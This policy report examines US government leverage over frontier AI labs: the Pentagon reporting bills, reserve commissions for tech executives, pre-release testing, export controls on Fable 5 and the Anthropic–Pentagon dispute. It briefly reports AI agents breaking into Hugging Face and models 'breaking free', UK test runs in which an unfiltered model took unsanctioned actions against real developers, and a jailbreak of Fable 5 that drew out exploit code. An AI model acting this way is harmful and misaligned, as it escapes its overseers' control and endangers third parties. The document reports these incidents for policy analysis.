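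In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a bill that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights. Contractors would also have to report security incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material. They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would cover companies with AI deals of $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. For the labs' 2025 agreements, coverage would depend largely on whether officials counted the $200 million ceiling or the $2 million committed at signing.

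Some lawmakers also want containment rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add them to a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was meanwhile working with companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc".

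### How much security, and how much influence?

Stronger protection for model weights would benefit people outside the Pentagon too. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the lab's classifiers or account bans, and the lab could not take it back. A company may also spend too little on defenses against a foreign intelligence service, because the rest of the country would bear much of the harm from a theft. These are good reasons for the government to set a minimum standard.

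The rules give officials the most influence over a lab's people and ownership. They can keep an engineer off a project, reject a proxy holder or make a foreign investment more trouble than it is worth. They have much less control over the model. A lab could also refuse all these demands by giving up classified work, and for most of the demands, it would lose only that business.

The reporting bills could give officials more influence over models. The Pentagon has a clear security interest in knowing who can copy the weights. Reports on "concerning" behavior would also be useful, but they would alert officials to new capabilities and give them a chance to ask for changes. A lab that depended on DCSA's discretion might agree to an informal request it would otherwise refuse. Published security requirements like those Congress ordered in Section 1513 carry less of that risk because a lab can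 show that it meets them.

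## Does making technology executives reserve officers give the military influence over their companies?

The Army has commissioned seven technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve since June 2025, but there is little sign that this has given it influence over their companies. They serve only a few days a year, are mostly not subject to military law the rest of the time, and are barred by the Army from official work that affects their finances. The only one who worked at a frontier lab when he was commissioned, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, left the company ten months later. The opposite concern, that a company benefits from having an executive in the Reserve, is better supported, although nobody has publicly traced a contract to one of these commissions.

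### Detachment 201

The executives belong to Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. The U.S. Army swore in the first four on 13 June 2025. According to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), members are part-time senior advisers who work on "targeted projects". The Army also hoped they would inspire other technology workers to serve without leaving their careers.

| Officer | Job in June 2025 | Latest known job |
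|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | The same |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | The same |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Head of Warp Sciences, a drug chemistry startup |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser to the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab; OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024 | Co-founder of Arda, a startup that applies AI to manufacturing |

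Sankar still held his post in October 2026, when he gave the interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), and TechRadar (2026) described Bosworth as Meta's technology chief in August. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports that Weil had moved to OpenAI's science project before he announced his departure on 17 April. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing* reports on McGrew's new company.

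Three more executives joined the unit on 10 June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). They are Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara, chief technology officer of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group and former vice president at Reddit. As far as is publicly known, nobody in the unit now works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI.

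Officers usually become lieutenant colonels in the second decade of their careers. Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels* explains that doctors, lawyers and other professionals who enter by direct commission mostly start as captains or majors. The first four executives skipped both the six-week course for direct-commission officers and the Army Fitness Test. The Army planned to give them up to two weeks of instruction, partly online and partly at Fort Benning, Georgia.

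The Army asked more of the second group of executives, who must pass annual fitness tests and qualify with weapons, though they too may do part of their training online. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that they signed eight-year contracts and owe at least 112 hours of service a year. They can do some of that service remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

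The Army credits the first group of four with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, its investment in government-owned arsenals and depots, and its strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that they had helped the Army send software developers to operational units and adapt self-driving-car technology to robots in the air and at sea. The Army has not published enough detail for an outsider to judge how much the four contributed.

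### Can the Army give an executive orders about the company?

Officers must obey lawful orders, but the executives who serve as reserve officers are not under military law on most days of the year. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, applies to reservists on active duty and during reserve training. Congress extended it to cover travel to and from training and the time between training periods on the same day or on consecutive days. An executive who does two hours of Army work in the morning and two more in the evening might therefore be under military law during a company meeting at noon.

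If a general had ordered Weil in January 2026, while Weil was on duty, to make ChatGPT refuse fewer military requests, the order would probably have been unlawful. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an order must relate to military duty and may not interfere with private affairs without a valid military purpose. Weil's decisions at OpenAI were part of his civilian job. The company could also have overruled him or given the task to someone else.

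The general would also have been asking Weil to risk committing a crime. The federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that affects their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part, and a willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The law would almost certainly cover an Army discussion of how OpenAI's model should treat military requests.

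The government can also call reservists to full-time active duty in a war or national emergency, and Miller stressed that these officers are "deployable assets". An officer's resignation takes effect only if the Army accepts it, so an executive might not be able to avoid a call-up by resigning. A hostile administration could in theory use a call-up to remove an executive from a company at a bad moment, but this would hurt the executive more than the company, which could appoint a replacement.

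### Information and loyalty

An executive who serves as a reserve officer could tell the Army what his company is building and which of its claims to doubt. This would add little for the frontier labs, because their 2025 contracts already provide for briefings on current and future models. The Army also promised to keep the two roles separate. Its spokesman Dave Butler said in Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) that firewalls would protect both the Army and the companies. Executives also normally owe their employers confidentiality.

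The Army probably learns more about the industry as a whole. A general who has never bought software can ask Bosworth how long a project should take, or how a technology company would recruit people for it. This advice could make the Army a better customer, able to bargain harder with every supplier, but that is still far from having a say in what Meta does.

Influence through loyalty is harder to rule out. An executive who wears the uniform, meets soldiers and hears about their problems may become more sympathetic to the Pentagon's requests, and may argue for them inside the company without being ordered to. Miller said the uniform changes how units treat the advisers, and it probably also affects how the advisers see the military.

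But the first four were hardly neutral about military work before they joined. Sankar already campaigned for "defense reformation" and worked for Palantir, which was known for its intelligence and military software. McGrew had also worked at Palantir, before joining OpenAI. People who oppose military work are unlikely to volunteer, so an executive's later support for the Pentagon is poor evidence that the commission changed their views.

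The dispute with Anthropic gives a rough test of whether having a reserve officer on staff influences a company. OpenAI, which still employed Weil, accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording in February 2026. Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks, though neither had anyone in the detachment. Three companies are too few to prove much, but commercial incentives and pressure from the Pentagon are enough to explain all three decisions, regardless of Weil's rank.

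Sankar's conduct is also mixed. In October 2026 he said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations, which was the account the department wanted the public to believe (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Three weeks later he said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic and that he did not regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). Palantir earns so much from the military that its technology chief would have reason to defend the Pentagon even without a commission. Even so, Palantir kept working with a company that Hegseth had tried to isolate.

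### What might the companies gain?

Most critics of Detachment 201 fear that the companies will influence the Army, rather than the reverse. Sankar's finances help explain why. Part-time pay at his rank would be roughly $10,000 a year, which he has pledged to a charity for soldiers. His Palantir stock and options are reportedly worth more than $200 million, so a 1 percent rise in the share price would earn him about 200 times his annual Army pay.

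The Army's recusal rules have caused some confusion. Two weeks after the first ceremony, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would not step aside from business dealings with the Pentagon. Steve Warren, the Army's spokesman at the time, said only that they would not make acquisition decisions. A year later, another spokesman, Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that recusal was mandatory for "any matter affecting the financial interests" of the members. He added that members file financial disclosures, that lawyers review each task and that the law bars members from choosing vendors.

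Both accounts may be right, because they seem to describe different roles the officers hold. Section 208 governs what people do for the government. It would stop Sankar from advising the Army, as a lieutenant colonel, to buy Palantir's software, but it does not by itself stop him from working on Palantir's Pentagon business as an executive.

The law also applies only to a "particular matter", roughly one that focuses on specific parties or an identifiable group such as an industry. An ethics agreement for a nominee to be the Army's general counsel uses the same term (U.S. Office of Government Ethics, 2025). A contract award clearly qualifies, but broad advice that the Army should make better use of data or hire more programmers may not. Palantir would still benefit if the Army decided that it needed more data analysis.

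Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this problem about a different appointment. Michael Obadal, a nominee for the Army's second-highest civilian post, planned to keep his shares in the weapons company Anduril and recuse himself where necessary. Warren wrote to him that recusal would not be enough, especially for Army work outside the narrow definition of a "particular matter", and asked him to sell the shares. The same gap in the law applies to part-time advisers, though Obadal would have had far more power than they do.

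The Army seems to have gone further than the law requires in at least one case. Miller said it had put "very tight guardrails" on Sankar, who could not work on AI programs as a reservist and had helped with talent management instead. Applying that standard to everyone would remove much of the danger, but it would also remove much of the reason to recruit these particular people. Because the disclosure forms are confidential, the public has to trust the Army's lawyers to notice each conflict.

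Checking for conflicts of interest may require looking well beyond contracts. Weil's new company wants to bring to the United States a kind of drug chemistry that pharmaceutical firms now outsource to China, especially to WuXi AppTec. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on its list of companies linked to China's military, though a judge blocked the listing in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Nothing suggests that Weil was involved in the Pentagon's decision. But an Army officer now runs a company that stands to gain when the Pentagon blacklists a competitor, a conflict nobody could have foreseen from his job in 2025. He has also joined the board of the rocket company Stoke Space (Mullick, 2026, *OpenAI’s Kevin Weil joins Stoke Space board as rocket startup grows*).

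The contracts awarded so far are weak evidence that the commissions have helped anyone win business. OpenAI's $200 million prototype agreement came three days after Weil took his oath, which looks bad, but a different part of the Pentagon awarded it and the talks must have begun earlier. Google, Anthropic and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling a month later, though none of them had an officer in the unit. Palantir was also a large supplier long before Sankar joined. A list attached to his biography for a 2024 hearing, posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), shows about $1.16 billion in Defense Department awards from 2021 onward.

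Knowledge and contacts are a more plausible benefit. An adviser who spends time with a unit learns what frustrates its soldiers and what its commanders want to buy, and brings that knowledge back to work. Military.com's reporters spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had done it. Several warned that future deals with these companies would look like favoritism even if they were fair. One congressional adviser was worried because it was unclear what such wealthy men stood to gain.

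On 1 July 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, the group warned that the officers could use nonpublic information to benefit their employers. No finding from the inspector general appears to be public.

Supporters of the program are thinking mainly about a future war. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, told Military.com that the country would need to call on more people like these executives in an Indo-Pacific conflict. She also suggested recruiting logistics experts from companies like UPS and FedEx. This is a good argument for reserve commissions in general, but it does not show that the Army needs serving executives of its own suppliers, when it could recruit people who have left the industry or work for companies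 that sell it nothing.

### Former officials on company boards

A seat on a lab's board gives someone far more power over the company than a part-time commission does. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He also joined its safety and security committee, which a few months later gained the authority to delay model releases over safety concerns.

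The government did not appoint Nakasone and cannot remove him, and as a director he has legal duties to the company. If he favors close cooperation with the military, that reflects his own judgment and experience, which OpenAI knew about when it chose him. Companies usually hire such people for their expertise and contacts. The Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of large technology companies, found in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) that Palantir had hired many veterans of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress, and describes this as a deliberate strategy.

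Nakasone is more exposed to military law than the executives in Detachment 201, because it covers retired regular officers who draw retired pay, whether or not they are on duty. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to lower his retired rank because of a video that told troops they could refuse illegal orders. A federal judge blocked the demotion the following month. The case might make a retired officer on a lab's board more hesitant to criticize the Pentagon in public, though there is no evidence that it has affected anything at OpenAI.

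Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025. Its members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan, and former CIA deputy director David Cohen. They could advise the company but not direct it. Six months later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its government business, so the members' connections did not make it comply or protect it from that loss.

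The Pentagon has also put executives on its own boards. Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he became the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board in 2016. He still chaired the Pentagon board and sat on Alphabet's board in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract. His position did not keep Google in a program the Pentagon cared about, so an executive's few days a year of reserve duty seem unlikely to give the military more influence over a company.

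Federal law generally requires advisory committees like Schmidt's to announce their meetings, open them to the public unless there is a reason to close them, and make their reports available. A reserve unit has no comparable duty, so the Army can get similar advice from Detachment 201 with much less public scrutiny.

### Knudsen and the dollar-a-year men

Butler said of the first four commissions, "There's plenty of precedent for this." In his view, the Army used to do it in wartime and now wanted to prepare beforehand. The best-known precedent is William Knudsen, the president of General Motors. He went to Washington in 1940 at President Roosevelt's request to help organize arms production. In January 1942 the Army made him a lieutenant general, four ranks above lieutenant colonel, and he directed production for the War Department until 1945.

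Knudsen had given up the presidency of General Motors and worked for the government full-time. He had real authority over production, whereas the officers of Detachment 201 advise on projects and go back to their companies. General Motors became the largest military contractor of the war, but the government controlled it through orders and contracts. Officials ended civilian car production early in 1942 under wartime powers that applied to every carmaker and did not depend on having a former company president in uniform.

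The "dollar-a-year men" are a closer match for today's officers. In both world wars, executives took government posts for a token salary while their companies continued to pay them. Unlike Sankar or Bosworth, they generally worked full-time in the agencies that ran the war economy, where they could affect orders and supplies for whole industries. In January 1942 a Senate committee under Harry Truman urged the government to stop using them, arguing that they could not be loyal to both the government and their companies, and that large companies were getting most of the contracts. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, kept them because he doubted he could find enough experienced people willing to live on a government salary.

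The Navy now gives a similar reason for its own version of Detachment 201. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary responsible for its personnel, said in November 2026 that the service has "limited financial levers" to compete for talent. *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reports that his Navy Innovation Unit will combine 15 existing reservists who have jobs in Silicon Valley with 10 founders and chief executives from outside, and that about 300 people applied for those 10 places. Kohlmann wants to let the newcomers "go run wild within our systems". If that happens, they will see much more of the Navy's technology than an adviser on talent management would, and the Navy's lawyers will find it harder to decide which problems each founder may work on.

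## Does the government get new models first, and can it delay their release?

US officials often get frontier models before the public does, under voluntary agreements with the labs. Congress has not given them general power to approve releases. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. OpenAI then delayed GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at officials' request.

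### Testing, early use and approval

A government body may test an unreleased model to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work. An agency may also use an unreleased model for its own work, such as searching military software for flaws. Or the law may require officials to approve a model before the company can release it. Only this approval requirement lets the government block a release, because testers or users who object can only ask the company to wait.

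Testing can still act as a veto in practice. Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into the software that runs hospital pumps, and the lab thinks the risk is small. The testers can't stop the launch, but they can take their results to an official who has other power over the lab, such as control over exports. A lab that expects this will probably wait until the testers are satisfied, even though no rule requires it to.

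Early use can have a similar effect. An agency using a new model to repair its own networks has a reason to want everyone else to wait until it finishes. A lab that hopes to sell to that agency may agree to delay the release.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, does much of the government's testing. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. With the addition of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements, announced on 5 May 2026, CAISI can now test models from Microsoft and all four labs that won Pentagon contracts in 2025.

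The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent institute, NIST.

Labs often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. If a classifier blocked every dangerous request, the testers would learn about the classifier but not about the model underneath.

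The agreements are voluntary, and so are any improvements a lab makes after the tests. The agreements go further than the briefings on future models in the Pentagon's contracts, because CAISI can test the models itself. But it has little money for testing. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and needs $84 million a year for the tasks in President Trump's AI action plan.

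Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on the labs' consent. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In late July it ran 122 trials of seven models on simulated corporate networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Some were by a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without safety filters, which targeted real software developers (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

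Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although comparable US organizations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this a first for a major model and says British officials fear that US labs are turning protectionist. Anthropic has not explained the decision. Its experience with export controls in June may have made it cautious about foreign access, but this is a guess.

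### Mythos and the agencies that received it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and voluntarily withheld it from the public. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them. Opus 4.6, the company's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

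There seems to be no public list of the government agencies that received Mythos, though the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly one. Anthropic has named several other offices it worked with on AI security policy, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices, but that doesn't mean they received the model.

By August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to its deputy director, who did not identify the companies in the government's new testing program (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA protects US national security networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it could use a powerful hacking model for either purpose. When the agency gets a model early, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is only testing the model or also using it.

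### The executive order of 2 June

Mythos led to the executive order that created the testing program. President Trump postponed signing it in May, after weeks of infighting over how strict it should be. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
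2. A lab can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The lab and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The public could wait more than a month for a new model, because the 30 days come before its release to other partners. The order also does not limit the government to testing the model during this time. It provides for conditions on confidentiality and use, but leaves the government to work them out with the labs.

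An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that it builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system, because a regulator would need this kind of benchmark to identify dangerous models. A standard clause at the end of the order leaves each department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

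### Export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

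Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter and had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the directive a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every lab would halt nearly all new releases.

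Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the finding is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, who could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, usually about particular customers. This ban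 covered every foreigner in the world, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extremely strong.

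In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises selected government agencies expanded early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign staff to work beside the testers, provide computing power for government research and share its threat reports before publishing them. Some of this continues work that began before the dispute, so it is hard to know how much the company conceded under pressure.

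Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. For those two weeks, at least, Anthropic did need the government's approval, because it could not legally restore foreign users' access until the government changed its order.

### GPT-5.6 from preview to release

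OpenAI's next model followed a different course, with no public order. OpenAI does not seem to have said when it finished training GPT-5.6, but the later steps are fairly clear:

- **By 12 June:** OpenAI is already working with the administration on the release.
- **24 June:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discusses the model with Lutnick, who wants to be sure that all relevant parts of the government have tested and approved it.
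- **25 June:** News emerges that two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, have asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners.
- **26 June:** OpenAI begins a limited preview on the day it had planned to launch the model publicly.
- **Late June to early July:** CAISI does more testing, and OpenAI sends technical experts to Washington to answer questions.
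- **7 July:** A source tells Axios that the administration has given the "green light" for a broad release, and OpenAI announces a date.
- **9 July:** The scheduled public launch.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Officials also gave input on who could use the model during its preview. OpenAI sent the government lists of customers and got feedback on them, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI executives said they could not share how the White House was making these decisions.

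The request delayed the public launch by 13 days. There is no clear public evidence that the request changed the model, whereas Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter.

The limited preview is unusually good evidence of government influence, because OpenAI said what it would otherwise have done. Altman called the preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI added in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI agreed to the preview because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release.

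OpenAI probably also had Fable 5 in mind. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". OpenAI had been cooperating before Anthropic received its directive, and a source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. The government might therefore have made the request anyway, but OpenAI had just seen how serious the consequences of refusing could be.

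Axios concluded in July that both companies' newest models had received government "nods" before wide release. That fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5, which the public had used for three days before the government intervened. The White House rejected the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. That was legally correct for OpenAI, which could have launched on 26 June without breaking any public order, but the company waited until the government had no more objections.

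### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with the labs. The agencies finished on time, and on 4 August White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Those who attended agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it.

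The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official said the administration does not share all its unclassified material with the public, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's text comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the company keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release.

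During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit the number of employees who can use it and log their access, to protect the lab's property from theft or misuse inside the government. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix a problem without delaying the launch.

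The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with other governments. No official text seems to have appeared by early December. It is also unclear whether officials have used the framework to ask for changes to any model released since August, so the two cases from June remain the best public evidence of how much they can influence a launch.

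### Security, favoritism and the law

The main security argument for early access is that it gives defenders time. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, whoever gets it first can repair or exploit them first. The June order therefore creates a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and distribute patches. It also directs agencies to help hospitals, small banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A few weeks of early access would not be enough to repair every flaw, but could make a large difference to the most exposed systems.

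Government testers may also know about foreign hacking methods that a lab has never seen. If they find a serious problem before launch, the lab can fix it without taking a product away from millions of customers. With Fable 5, however, the government took part in testing the safeguards and still withdrew the model three days after launch. One source told Axios that an agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

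Keeping the framework secret makes favoritism harder to detect. A company that has read it can plan its training and launch dates around it, while a smaller rival may not know whether its next model is covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Excluding open models from the framework should reduce the burden on those developers, but they still can't check the wording.

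The choice of trusted partners could matter even more. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or holds back a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

Some observers suspected that the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken that theory, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. But OpenAI received a request and could prepare for it, while Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately. The report of a jailbreak in a model already on sale may explain the difference, but outsiders can't rule out retaliation without seeing the government's evidence.

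The administration can also obtain more by asking than it can require by law. Courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing system that had no statute behind it, according to a separate analysis in Just Security. But if a lab agrees to a request, there may be no order for a court to review. The executive order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab could not rely on it alone to hold the government to its promise of no licensing.

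The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary preapproval system. TechTarget notes that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. A lab that sells to the Pentagon would have more to lose by refusing than one with no federal business. However, the export controls on Fable 5 show that officials can also threaten a lab's ordinary sales.

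Despite its complaint about Fable 5, Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would let officials veto a release, but they would have to give reasons, and a lab could challenge them.

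## What happened when a lab refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in California found most of these measures unlawful. An appeals court in Washington upheld one of them, Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts, and it was still in force in early December.

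### The talks

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions for the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

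Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, discussed the issue and traded draft contract language by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei mainly argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, which Anthropic had concluded from training and testing it, and that a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

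Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the two limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. The Pentagon could have answered a worry about reliability with more testing or a better model, but neither would have resolved the moral objection, since a more capable Claude would also be better at mass surveillance.

Both sides argued publicly while their private emails stayed polite. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies, and spoke to the New York Times about those limits in February. Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts and said it would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

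The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions.

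### What the two threats meant

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before their other work. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to get parts sooner. Hegseth threatened a less common use of it, forcing a company to supply its product on terms it had already rejected.

The act probably doesn't go that far. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it did not make a version of Claude trained to refuse nothing. The government could have replied that the terms were not fixed, because Anthropic had already relaxed its policy for national security customers. Lawfare noted that the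 administration apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, so the question never reached a court.

A supply chain designation, by contrast, keeps a product out. In March, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

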